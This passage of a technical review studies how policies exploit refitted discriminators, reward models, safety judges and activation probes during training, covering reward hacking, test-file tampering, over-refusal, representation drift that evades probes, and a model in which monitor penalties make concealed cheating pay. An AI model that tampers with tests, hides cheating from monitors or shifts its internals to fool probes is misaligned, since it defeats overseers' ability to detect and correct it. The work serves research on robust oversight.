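Refitting usually reduces exploitation, but it doesn't reliably stop it. In Chi and colleagues' distillation experiment, the policy soon exploited a frozen discriminator by producing overlong responses, and regularly updating the discriminator prevented this. But a refit corrects the discriminator only on outputs the policy has already produced, and the policy then moves on to others. The two models may converge or keep cycling, and even if they converge, the result may be no safer than before.

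### Two models that circle each other

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced a GAN to one parameter on each side. In their Dirac-GAN, every reference example is the number 0, and the policy always outputs a single number $\theta$. The discriminator gives an output $y$ the logit $\psi y$, so the slope $\psi$ is all it can learn. If a high logit means "reference", binary cross-entropy has the discriminator maximise $\log\sigma(-\psi\theta)$ while the policy minimises it. With very small steps, the two parameters then follow

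$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \psi\,\sigma(\psi\theta), \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = -\theta\,\sigma(\psi\theta)$$

One can think of $\theta$ as how much longer the policy's answers are than the reference answers, and of $\psi$ as how much the discriminator rewards length. Suppose the answers start out too long ($\theta = 1$) and the discriminator ignores length ($\psi = 0$). The discriminator learns to penalise length, so $\psi$ becomes negative and the answers get shorter. When $\theta$ reaches 0, the policy matches the reference perfectly, but $\psi$ is now −1, its lowest value. The discriminator's gradient is zero at this point, so nothing pushes $\psi$ back towards 0, and the answers keep getting shorter. Once they are shorter than the reference answers, $\psi$ starts to rise, and the same overshoot happens in the opposite direction.

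Near the equilibrium $\theta = \psi = 0$, $\sigma(\psi\theta)$ is about 1/2. The equations become $d\theta/dt = \psi/2$ and $d\psi/dt = -\theta/2$, whose eigenvalues are $\pm i/2$. Their real part is zero, so the pair circles the equilibrium. It would spiral in if the real part were negative and out if it were positive. The full equations also keep $\theta^2+\psi^2$ constant, so the pair never gets closer to the equilibrium.

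Real training takes finite steps of size $h$, which can make things worse. If both models update simultaneously, each step near the equilibrium multiplies their distance from it by $\sqrt{1+h^2/4}$. With $h = 0.1$ this factor is only 1.00125, but over 1,000 steps the distance grows about 3.5-fold while the pair circles the equilibrium about eight times. Smaller steps slow the growth without reversing it. When the two models took turns to update, as they do in the refit loop, Mescheder and colleagues found stable cycles instead of an outward spiral. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) shows that the pairwise version of the Dirac-GAN has the same gradients as the original, so the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't help.

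This example doesn't prove that a chat model and its discriminator must cycle, because its two distributions sit on separate points, whereas a chat model gives nearly every string some probability. Earlier work showed that, under certain assumptions, GAN training converges near the equilibrium when both distributions are spread out. However, Mescheder and colleagues point out that when the distributions are concentrated near a thin surface, the eigenvalues are very close to the imaginary axis, and convergence may then require impractically small steps. Two chat models whose typical responses hardly overlap might be in a similar position. The swings in story length in Damani and colleagues' experiments look like such a cycle.

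### Faults that drop out of the refit

The Dirac-GAN has only one fault to correct. A real discriminator could in principle detect many faults at once, including ones the policy stopped producing long ago, but refitting it on the latest outputs does not train it to do so.

*Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the reference data form eight clusters arranged in a ring and the generator has collapsed onto one of them. The discriminator learns that this cluster is over-represented and pushes the generator to a neighbouring one. The generator keeps moving round the ring until it returns to the first cluster, which the discriminator no longer recognises as a sign of generated data.

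The discriminator forgets old faults for two reasons. Once the policy stops producing a fault, the fault appears in neither class, so the discriminator's loss no longer depends on how it scores that fault. Training on newer faults also changes weights that the network used to detect the old one. *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting* (2018) reports substantial forgetting in a toy setting even though the successive tasks were similar. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, found forgetting in GANs with a single fixed target, and it was worse when the generator's successive distributions differed more.

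Liang and colleagues also tried a method that stores no old samples. They penalised changes to the discriminator weights that had mattered most for recognising earlier outputs, and gradually reduced the influence of the oldest outputs. This improved both image and text generation, which suggests that forgetting was part of the problem, although the penalty may also have helped by slowing the discriminator's learning.

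A policy can retain a fault long after the fault stops appearing in the samples. Suppose each refit uses 256 new responses, and the policy still produces a certain disguised harmful response once in 10,000 times. On average, that response appears in one refit out of 39. When it does, the discriminator scores it before training on it. If the discriminator no longer detects the fault and gives the response the only high score in a group of eight, its advantage is +2.65, the largest possible for a group of that size, and the policy becomes more likely to produce it. The next refit may correct the score, but only if one example among 256 changes the discriminator enough.

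### What the theory of repeated retraining promises

Similar loops occur outside AI training. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of models that change the data they are meant to predict. For a discriminator with parameters $\phi$, let $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ be the distribution of labelled responses that results from training a policy against it. Repeated retraining then means

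$$\phi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\phi_t)}\big[\ell(z;\phi)\big]$$

where $z$ is a labelled response and $\ell$ is the loss. A discriminator is performatively stable if this step returns the same discriminator.

A stable discriminator does not always exist. Suppose, adapting an example from Perdomo and colleagues, that the discriminator estimates the probability that a response opening with an apology is harmful. If the estimate is below 1/2, the policy disguises all its harmful responses with apologies, so the correct estimate becomes 1. If it is 1/2 or more, the policy drops the disguise and only genuine refusals open with an apology, so the correct estimate becomes 0. Retraining then makes the estimate alternate between 1 and 0 forever, although every refit is perfectly accurate on the data it receives.

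Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining does converge if the data react weakly enough. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how far the distribution of responses moves for a given change in $\phi$, let $s$ limit how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, and let $\gamma > 0$ be the least curvature of the loss. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most

$$\rho = \frac{\varepsilon s}{\gamma}$$

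With $\rho = 0.5$, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of about 1,000. If $\rho$ is 1 or more, or if the loss lacks the required smoothness or curvature, retraining can fail to converge. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that the earlier analysis doesn't cover values of $\rho$ far above 1.

Chat models probably do not meet these conditions. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) point out in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that a small change in a reward model can greatly change the optimal policy. Under KL penalties as weak as those described earlier, raising one response's score by 0.01 can make it thousands of times more probable. Policies that train for only a few steps between refits change far less, which is one argument for refitting often. The loss of a large neural network also lacks the curvature the theorem requires.

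Even if retraining converges, the result may be poor, because a stable discriminator is only the best one available for the responses it brings about. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that a stable point can have the highest possible loss. In a version of their example, the data consist of the single value $z = 0.75\phi$ and the loss is $-\phi z + \phi^2/2$. Retraining treats $z$ as fixed, so $\phi_{t+1} = 0.75\,\phi_t$ and $\phi$ shrinks to 0. But when we account for how $z$ changes with $\phi$, the loss is $-0.25\,\phi^2$, which is highest at $\phi = 0$.

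Miller and colleagues recommend minimising the loss while accounting for how the data changes in response to the discriminator. This would not make a policy safe either, because the loss measures how well the discriminator predicts labels. A policy that often gave harmful but easily recognised responses would produce a very low loss.

### How much each label depends on the discriminator

Convergence to a good result depends heavily on how much of each label comes from the discriminator itself. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a simple case. Let $f_t(y)$ be the current score of response $y$, and $f^*(y)$ the part of its label that doesn't depend on the discriminator. If the average label is $a f^*(y) + b f_t(y)$, least-squares retraining with a penalty $\delta$ on large scores gives

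$$f_{t+1}(y) = \frac{a f^*(y) + b f_t(y)}{1+\delta}$$

We first consider $\delta = 0$. If an outside judge supplies every label, then $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and the scores are right after one round. If the old scores supply every label, then $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, and the errors never change. If the judge labels a random 10% of responses and the old scores label the rest, the error shrinks by 10% per round, so reducing it tenfold takes about 22 rounds. When $b$ is 1 or more, the scores don't converge by themselves, but Hardt shows that a penalty larger than $b-1$ makes them converge to a multiple of $f^*$, which has the wrong scale but ranks responses correctly. If $b$ varies between responses, the scale varies too and the ranking can be wrong.

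This result's implications for safety are limited because Hardt's signal $f^*$, the part of the label that stays the same when the discriminator changes, includes any fixed bias of the judge. If the judge always passes harmful responses that open with a refusal, repeated retraining converges to a discriminator that passes them too. The result also assumes unlimited data and some probability of sampling every response, so it doesn't cover faults that stop appearing in the samples.

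Correct labels may also fail to help if the reward model is too simple. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe a loop in which the policy exploits a reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting outputs reinforces them. They trace this to the policy's objective, which treats the reward model as fixed. If the objective accounted for the next refit, the policy would discount overrated responses, because their scores are about to fall. Their correction adds a term for this effect. In its simplest practical form, the term is a multiple of the change in a response's score between the last two versions of the reward model, so responses whose scores have just fallen earn less reward.

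In a small simulation where the true quality was known, the ordinary policy first approached the best output and then drifted away from it, even though the reward model was regularly refitted on correct values. This was more likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality, and a larger one often helped considerably. There is less evidence from language models. Gauthier and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 500 rounds while another model supplied new preference labels. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, their practical correction won 55% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. A version that used the labelling model's judgements directly won 63%, but it also had more information when choosing responses. Neither figure shows whether the ordinary policy got worse over time.

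### Four rounds with fresh gold labels

Wolf and colleagues' study is the most systematic test of refitting with outside labels. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, stood in for people and supplied the gold score. Each of the four rounds went as follows:

1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
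2. The gold model marked the better response in each pair.
3. A new reward model trained on these labels, starting from the same base model every time.
4. A policy trained against the new reward model for 6,000 steps, with a weak KL penalty.

The study compared ways of carrying information from one round to the next. The reward model could learn from the latest labels alone, from all labels so far, or from a sample of all labels as large as one round's set. The policy could train against the latest reward model or a combination of all of them. It could start each round from the original model, from where it finished the previous round, or from a point between that round's start and end. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds.

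Exploitation shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at that distance. But the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a gap between the reward model's score and the gold score remained in every configuration. Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of the two scores, which moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round. The two scores can therefore have similar averages and still differ on particular responses.

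Training on all labels collected so far worked best. This may be because the older labels covered old faults, or because there was more data, since the fourth reward model was trained on 4,000 pairs instead of 1,000. The constant-size sample also contained old labels but did only slightly better than the latest labels alone, which suggests that the amount of data mattered more. Combining reward models did worse than pooling the data at 70 million parameters, but nearly as well at 160 million.

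Results depended heavily on where the policy started each round. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that trained against the same kind of reward model but restarted from the original model improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to long optimisation, which left the policy producing too narrow a range of responses to find better ones. Starting from an intermediate point gave steady improvement on average but didn't rescue the most over-optimised runs. A better reward model can therefore fail to correct a policy that has already exploited a worse one.

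This matters for the refit loop because the policy normally continues from its latest state. But Wolf and colleagues trained their policies for 6,000 steps between refits, while many adversarial methods refit after every batch. More frequent refits may correct a fault before the policy has narrowed so far.

The setup also favoured refitting, because the model that defined the gold score supplied the new labels for every refit, so the judge was right by construction. Safety training has no such judge. In the Jev experiment, two stronger models recognised only one of the ten harmful responses that the classifier had confidently passed.

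### Test-tampering under an updated discriminator

VARL, Damani and colleagues' method, refits the discriminator without anyone labelling the policy's outputs as good or bad. In the flawed-test task described earlier, the policy could cheat by editing the test file, as 10% of the demonstrations did. The gold score came from running each program against the original test.

Tampering under VARL rose around step 30 and then fell to about 1%. Training on the test result alone left tampering above 96% with KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. Damani and colleagues say the KL penalty fails because it works token by token, and a tampered file can reuse most of the tokens and patterns of an honest one. The discriminator scores the whole output and can learn to detect that the file has changed. True accuracy under VARL rose from 20% to 60%, close to that of a model trained directly on the gold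 score.

Detecting the tampering was not enough by itself, because the discriminator's score also had to be combined with the test result in the right way. VARL multiplies the two, and adding them instead made performance on this task much worse. Suppose the discriminator gives tampered outputs 0.02 and honest ones 0.50, tampering always passes the test, and the policy can honestly solve 20% of the puzzles. If the rewards are added, tampering earns 1.02 and honest attempts earn 0.70 on average. If they are multiplied, tampering earns 0.02 and honest attempts earn 0.10 on average. A refit that correctly identifies a fault will therefore not remove it unless the new score outweighs any other reward the fault brings.

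The task also suited the discriminator, because there was one main way to cheat, it left a visible change in a file, and it became far more common in the policy's outputs than in the demonstrations. A harmful answer that resembles a safe one is harder to detect. Damani and colleagues report no run with a frozen discriminator, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of refitting from the effect of having a discriminator, although the rise and fall around step 30 suggests that the updates mattered. Damani and colleagues say that the method will not always prevent reward hacking.

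### Penalties written during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynalize, a method that leaves the reward model unchanged and corrects its score with written rules. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses and their scores. It looks for undesirable patterns in the high-scoring responses and can add one new penalty each time. A smaller model checks every response against the current list of penalties, and each match subtracts 0.5 points from the reward. Dynalize removes a penalty when none of the sampled responses in a step triggers it.

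They trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to counselling patients and writing short stories. Separate benchmarks, scored by a language model, served as the gold score:

| Training | Counselling (1–6), best and final | Stories (0–100), best and final |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69, 3.37 | 58.9, 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92, 3.80 | 62.1, 60.5 |

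With the reward model alone, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic". With the penalties, "Okay" openings became more common in the same way until a penalty for them was added. Benchmark scores still fell slightly from their peaks, so the penalties reduced exploitation but did not end it. The model that wrote the penalties also scored the benchmarks, but two other judges gave similar results for counselling.

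The list of penalties also shows something like forgetting. A penalty for excessive length was added to the story-writing list at step 25, dropped out, and had to be added again at step 45. It dropped out because the latest sample contained no overlong stories, not because a network had forgotten anything.

Baldo and colleagues then used the faults they had found to retrain the counselling reward model, adding about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. In each new pair, the preferred response triggered no penalty and the rejected response triggered at least one. A policy trained against the new reward model showed the same rise and fall on the benchmark, but mostly exploited different faults. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences had barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, and did not indicate that the new model would also be exploited.

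The experiment shows that one round of correction can shift exploitation elsewhere without ending it, but it doesn't test continual refitting, since the new reward model stayed fixed while the policy trained. The new labels also depended partly on the old reward model. A response had to score in that model's top quarter to count as preferred, so any error that the written penalties did not cover could pass into the new model.

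### When a refit removes, moves or hides exploitation

When labels record whether an output came from the policy or the reference source, refitting can remove a fault that the policy produces more often than the reference source, provided the discriminator can recognise it, as with the tampered tests. Exploitation continues if the policy switches to another such fault, and the policy can return to the first one if the discriminator has forgotten it. Refitting on these labels can't expose a fault that the policy commits exactly as often as the reference source. Discriminator accuracy near chance then looks like success, even though the fault remains.

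Labels from an outside judge can remove a fault even if the reference data contain it, provided that the fault appears in the sample and the judge detects it. Wolf and colleagues' results show how well this works when the judge is always right, though some exploitation remains after four rounds. If the judge misses some faults, the outcome is harder to measure. Suppose that 1,000 responses include 60 blunt harmful ones, which the judge detects, and 10 disguised ones, which it labels safe. If training replaces all the blunt ones with disguised ones, the judge's estimate of harm falls from 6% to 0%, while the true rate stays at 7%. If the same judge also supplies the gold score, the measured exploitation can be zero.

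Labels from the discriminator itself are the most likely to hide exploitation, because refitting on them reinforces its errors and can therefore lower its loss. Correcting a fault that the discriminator scores highly normally requires labels from another source.

Developers can check for forgetting and hidden faults during training. If they keep examples of every fault they have found and rescore them after each refit, a rising score shows that the discriminator is forgetting a fault before the policy returns to it. To find hidden faults, they need a second judge to label the policy's latest responses, one that wasn't used in the refit and doesn't share the first judge's errors. For subtle harms, the second judge may have to be a person with relevant expertise.

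## Does this happen with toxicity classifiers, harm judges and probes of a model's internals?

Policies do exploit real safety signals, but not in every setting. Exploitation has been common where the unwanted behaviour earns its own reward, such as credit for passing a test, and rarer where the policy can get a full score by refusing. There is much less evidence about refitting the classifier, judge or probe, because most of these experiments kept them fixed during training.

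### Harmlessness models refitted on human labels

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained chat models of up to 52 billion parameters to score well on a preference model, a reward model that learns from human comparisons. To look for exploitation, they split the comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and used only one as the reward. The two models' scores agreed early in training. Later the unused model scored the policy lower than the reward model did, which suggests the policy was exploiting the reward model. This test would not detect errors that both models shared.

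The policy's scores on harmful prompts reached the top of the range in the preference model's data. Some earlier policies had given the same exaggerated reply to almost any sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user sounded unhappy. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to the labels. Their workers had marked the more harmful of two responses, so the data showed what to avoid but not what a good answer looked like, and a flat refusal was probably enough for a very good score. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests helped somewhat, though more labels of the same kind would not have helped much.

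They also refitted the preference model on comparisons of their latest policies' responses, together with older data. In a controlled test with datasets of equal size, people clearly preferred the policy trained on the updated mixture. The test covered only helpfulness, so it doesn't show that refitting a harmlessness score works.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did refit a safety signal. They put a 7-billion-parameter model through three cycles, each with new human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, a new reward model and a new "cost model" that scored harm. From the second cycle on, they also searched for prompts that provoked harmful answers. Because each cycle changed the prompts, labels and scoring models together, comparing the cycles can't isolate the effect of refitting.

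Over-refusal remains a common side effect. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a safety judge that scored responses to both harmful and harmless prompts in order to discourage unnecessary refusals. Reinforcement learning raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms but lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. A later training stage lowered the first figure by 4.4% and raised the second by 9.9%. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists over-refusal among the main failures when models answer safety questions about images. As with the guard-only reward in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, over-refusal counts as exploitation only if the gold score includes usefulness.

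### A fixed judge with two forms of reward

One comparison in the Jev experiments changed only the form of the reward. When Lee and colleagues used the judge's probability as the reward, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed, as measured by their primary reference judge, fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven. When they instead gave a reward of 1 if the probability of harm was below 50% and 0 otherwise, that amount rose significantly in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. Attack success on HarmBench still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have accepted this reward.

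Group-relative advantages are a plausible explanation. Suppose seven responses to a harmful prompt are refusals with a harm probability of 0.001, and the eighth is a disguised harmful response with a probability of 0.05. With a thresholded reward, all eight earn 1 and the policy learns nothing. When the reward is one minus the harm probability, the harmful response earns 0.95 and the others earn 0.999, which gives the harmful response an advantage of −2.65. Amplifying such a small difference is useful here because the judge's small differences contain real information about harm.

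However, the probability reward made answers less useful. On the general instructions in AlpacaEval, the trained policies won only 23% and 34% of comparisons against the starting Llama model. Adding a helpfulness score on harmless prompts raised these win rates to 59% and 53%, with HarmBench attack success at 1.7% and 3.3%. Over-refusal stayed erratic across the Llama and Qwen runs with these two rewards, and the final policies refused between 16% and 77% of the safe but suspicious-looking prompts in OR-Bench-Hard.

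Lee and colleagues recommend testing a judge on human-labelled responses before training, using two outside judges to track both the amount and the share of passed harm during training, and then having people audit the final responses. Before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful test responses and raised no confident false alarms. Llama-Guard-3, an open guard model, confidently missed 15 of the same 30, compared with about three if the two models' errors were independent. A second guard model may therefore be a weak check on the first.

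They repeated the offline tests on a new version of Jev. The two versions agreed on at least 98% of verdicts in every dataset, and the number of confident misses went from 30 to 29. Refitting a judge also produces a new version, so it would make sense to repeat these tests after each substantial refit.

### Two reasons for a low probe score

A text classifier gives the same text the same score however the policy changes, but a probe may not, because it takes the policy's activations as input and training changes those too. Let $h_\theta(x,y)$ be the trained model's activations on prompt $x$ and response $y$, and let $f$ be a probe that maps activations to a probability of harm. The probability $f(h_\theta(x,y))$ can fall because the responses have changed or because the model now represents the same responses differently.

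A developer can partly separate these causes by running the new responses through a frozen copy of the starting model, with activations $h_0$. Leaving out the prompt for brevity, the change in score from an old response to a new one is

$$f(h_\theta(y_{\text{new}})) - f(h_0(y_{\text{old}})) = \underbrace{f(h_0(y_{\text{new}})) - f(h_0(y_{\text{old}}))}_{\text{change in text}} + \underbrace{f(h_\theta(y_{\text{new}})) - f(h_0(y_{\text{new}}))}_{\text{change in representation}}$$

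If the average probability of harm fell from 0.80 to 0.10, but the frozen copy gives the new responses 0.60, then the change in the text accounts for 0.20 of the fall and the change in the representation accounts for 0.50. The 0.20 combines real improvement with any new errors the probe makes on the changed text, and separating them requires a gold score.

Representations also drift for other reasons, so the second part doesn't prove exploitation either. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with no probe in the reward. A probe fitted to the starting model gave positive scores to problems whose answer could be derived from the prompt. In ten runs where honesty collapsed, its average score on underivable problems ended between +2 and +13, on the wrong side of the cutoff. Derivable problems still scored much higher, at +22 to +27. The probe could still tell the two kinds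 apart, but its old cutoff no longer worked. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random derivable problem above a random underivable one, was 0.92–0.99.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) applied frozen-copy scoring to 266 published runs that had trained coding models with penalties from deception probes. The gold measure was the gap between the share of programs that passed a visible test and the share that passed all tests. In 119 runs, the probe score on the trained model's activations was at most 0.1, but 75 of these runs had a gap above 10 percentage points. The frozen copy gave scores above 0.1 in 52 of the 119 runs, including 42 of the 75 with large gaps. Of the 67 runs with low scores on both, 33 had a large gap. The check therefore caught more than half of the failures that the first score had missed, but it also rejected ten runs with small gaps. These results don't show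 that the penalties caused the failures, since gaps above 30 points were less common with larger penalties (13 of 90 runs at the largest penalty, 46 of 86 at the smallest).

### Rewards from a frozen copy

Developers can also run the probe on the frozen copy during training, so that the policy gains nothing by changing its own activations. The probe's score is then a fixed function of the text, with the errors that any fixed text classifier can have. The probe also becomes less useful, because the frozen copy's activations can't show what the current policy computed but didn't write down.

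*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this design to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B, an open chat model. The probes learned from labels by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, and stayed fixed for the 360 training steps. False claims, as graded by Gemini, fell by 58%, but most of the fall came from corrections and retractions added while the model was answering, with a probe choosing the best of 32 attempts. The policy alone made 10% fewer false claims. It made almost as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so the reduction didn't come from saying less. The reward probes also selected equally good corrections when they read the trained policy's activations instead of the frozen copy's. However, the labels and the gold score both came from Gemini, so any errors the probes had learned from it would be hard to see.

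*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) had a more independent gold score. It targeted padding, which is reasoning that continues after a model could already give the right answer. A fixed probe scored each response on a frozen copy of the model, and responses above a threshold received zero reward and zero advantage. On programming problems with an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of responses the probe flagged fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. GPT-4.1, which was not given the probe's scores, judged 73% of a sample free of padding, up from 49%. The final model solved 24 of 131 test problems, compared with 28 after ordinary training, but this difference is too small to show whether the filter reduced ability. These studies show that optimising against a probe can bring real improvement, though they tested padding and false claims rather than harm.

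### Training against toxicity probes

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared probes with a text classifier. Their policy, Gemma-3-1B without safety training, wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments, and the probe or classifier being tested picked the least and most toxic reply to each. They then trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more probable without a separate reward model. Before training, 23% of replies were toxic.

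| Signal that chose the pairs | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Average of ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The text classifier had an advantage because it also supplied the gold score and the labels for the probes. With 100 test prompts and one run per method, the differences in toxicity are well within the noise. More surprisingly, toxicity remained easier to detect after training on probe scores than after training on classifier scores.

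Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on probe-based preferences encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads. A simpler factor may be that the probes scored all replies once, on the starting model's activations, before DPO began. The policy could not improve those scores by changing its representations, so this experiment is more like scoring with a frozen copy of the model than repeatedly refitting the probe during training.

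A second experiment did apply pressure to the activations. The model learned to predict toxic comments word by word, with a penalty whose gradient passed through a fixed probe. Because the text was given, the model could lower the penalty only by changing how it represented the text. Toxic replies rose to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. The fixed probe's AUROC was 0.942 with the penalty, compared with 0.974 without it. Newly trained probes reached 0.973 on the penalized model, so its activations still contained the information needed to detect toxicity.

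Using ten probes instead of one did not reduce toxicity further in either experiment. It improved held-out detection under DPO, from 0.938 to 0.994, but not under the direct penalty (0.947 with one probe, 0.943 with ten). The ten probes had quite different weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25 (1 would mean the same direction), but they all learned from the same classifier's labels and could share its mistakes. Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles add little when developers can retrain a probe afterwards. They did not train the policy further against the retrained probes, so we don't know whether those probes would have stayed reliable when used as a reward.

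### Penalties during reinforcement learning

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran a harder test in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a known loophole that let it collect the reward without a correct solution. They penalized responses flagged by a fixed monitor, which was either a probe on the policy's own activations or a larger language model acting as judge. The gold measure was a direct check for use of the loophole. Over ten runs per condition, most policies still learned to use the loophole. Their ability to solve problems ended slightly above the starting level with the judge and slightly below it with the probe.

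Low accuracy was not the main reason. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping the correct labels, and those with 70% or 90% accuracy worked as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. Random errors give the policy no pattern to learn. With the 90% monitor, the incentives also favour honest work. A correct solution earned 3.0 and code that compiled earned 0.5. If the monitor's penalty is 3.0, using the loophole has an expected reward of $3.5 - 0.9\times 3 = 0.8$. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and was wrongly penalised 10% of the time, so its expected reward is $0.5 + 0.35\times 3 - 0.1\times 3 = 1.25$. By the same arithmetic, the loophole has the higher expected reward once accuracy drops below about 82%.

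Scores from the frozen copy showed that the policies first benefited from errors the probe already made on text. The representations shifted only after loophole use had become common. No gradient passed through the probe, so an ordinary numerical penalty was enough for this shift to occur. The representations did not shift when Wong and colleagues dropped flagged responses from training instead of penalising them, so the penalty is a likely cause in this setting.

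The closest thing to a refit was a probe trained on outputs from three earlier, unmonitored runs. When those runs were repeated with the same random seeds, the probe prevented loophole use completely, with no drift. It also suppressed loophole use on seven new seeds, but its score on the trained model's activations fell 0.32 below its score on the frozen copy's. Data from earlier policies therefore helped but did not keep the probe reliable in new runs. The probe stayed fixed within each run, so the experiment didn't test continual refitting.

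More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, although all the judges had looked similar beforehand. In three runs where the training judge's accuracy dropped by 43%, the accuracy of three judges outside the training loop also dropped, by 30–34%. A judge can therefore be a poor gold score even if it plays no part in training.

Stronger penalties made loophole use less common but coincided with more representation drift. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had the highest weight, 40% of runs ended up giving only incorrect answers. Dropping flagged responses avoided drift but did not stop policies from exploiting the probe's errors on text. Without a monitor, 60% of runs on the easy problem set learned the loophole, compared with all runs on the hard set.

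Wong and colleagues then combined these lessons in two other tasks, making the monitors more sensitive, using easier problems, and either choosing a stronger judge or dropping the responses that the probe flagged. In medical chat, where a flawed reward favoured agreeing with patients' wrong guesses, the improved probe cut such agreement by 22.4 percentage points and the improved judge by 23.2, to the level of training without the flaw. In writing biographies, where the reward favoured detail over truth, the improved judge eliminated the problem but the probe reduced it by only 9 points. The probe detected 68% of false responses in its own training data but only about 30% of those that arose during the policy's training.

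### When a penalty favours concealment

Hochberg's model explains why a penalty can make unwanted behaviour less visible without ending it. An agent faces tasks, some of which honest work cannot solve, and can work honestly, cheat overtly, cheat in a concealed way, or report that the task is unsolvable. Concealed cheating simply means cheating that the monitor detects less often, whatever the reason. Success earns 1, cheating costs $k$ and concealment costs a further $c$. If the monitor detects overt cheating with probability $d_O$ and concealed cheating with probability $d_K$, and detected cheating loses its reward, the two pay

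$$u_O = 1 - d_O - k, \qquad u_K = 1 - d_K - c - k$$

Concealed cheating therefore pays more than overt cheating whenever $d_O - d_K > c$. In the main numerical case, $d_O = 0.9$, $d_K = 0.1$, $k = 0.01$ and $c = 0.02$, while honest work on a solvable task costs 0.05:

| Action | No penalty | Penalty | Reward for cheating removed | Penalty plus paid reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work, solvable task | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
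| Overt cheating | 0.99 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.97 | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.87 |
| Correct report, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| False report, solvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

The penalty makes honest work the better choice again on tasks that the agent knows it can solve. On unsolvable tasks, honest work earns nothing, while concealed cheating earns 0.87. When the agent is unsure, the expected return from honest work is 0.95 times its estimated chance of success, so concealed cheating has the higher expected return once the agent's estimate that the task is unsolvable exceeds 8.4%.

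Removing the reward for all cheating, for example by repairing the faulty test, takes away the advantage of concealment. A reward of 1 for honest reports also works when the agent knows which tasks are unsolvable. The developer in this example checks 20% of reports and gives no reward for those it finds false, so a false report earns 0.80 on average. But an agent that thinks a task has an 8.4% to 35% chance of being unsolvable still does best by concealing. Timing also mattered in simulations with one small network for all tasks. Concealment persisted in 50 of 100 runs when the penalty and the reward for honest reports began together, while 98 of 100 runs ended in honest reporting when that reward came first.

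The model assumes that concealed cheating already occurs at least occasionally, that its costs count in training, and that the policy learns separately for tasks with different odds of success. Nobody has measured these costs or beliefs for a language model. The detection rates are also fixed, so the model describes a monitor that is never refitted. Refitting could raise $d_K$, but in this example $d_K$ would have to exceed 0.97 before concealed cheating on unsolvable tasks became unprofitable, and overt cheating would remain slightly profitable until $d_O$ exceeded 0.99.

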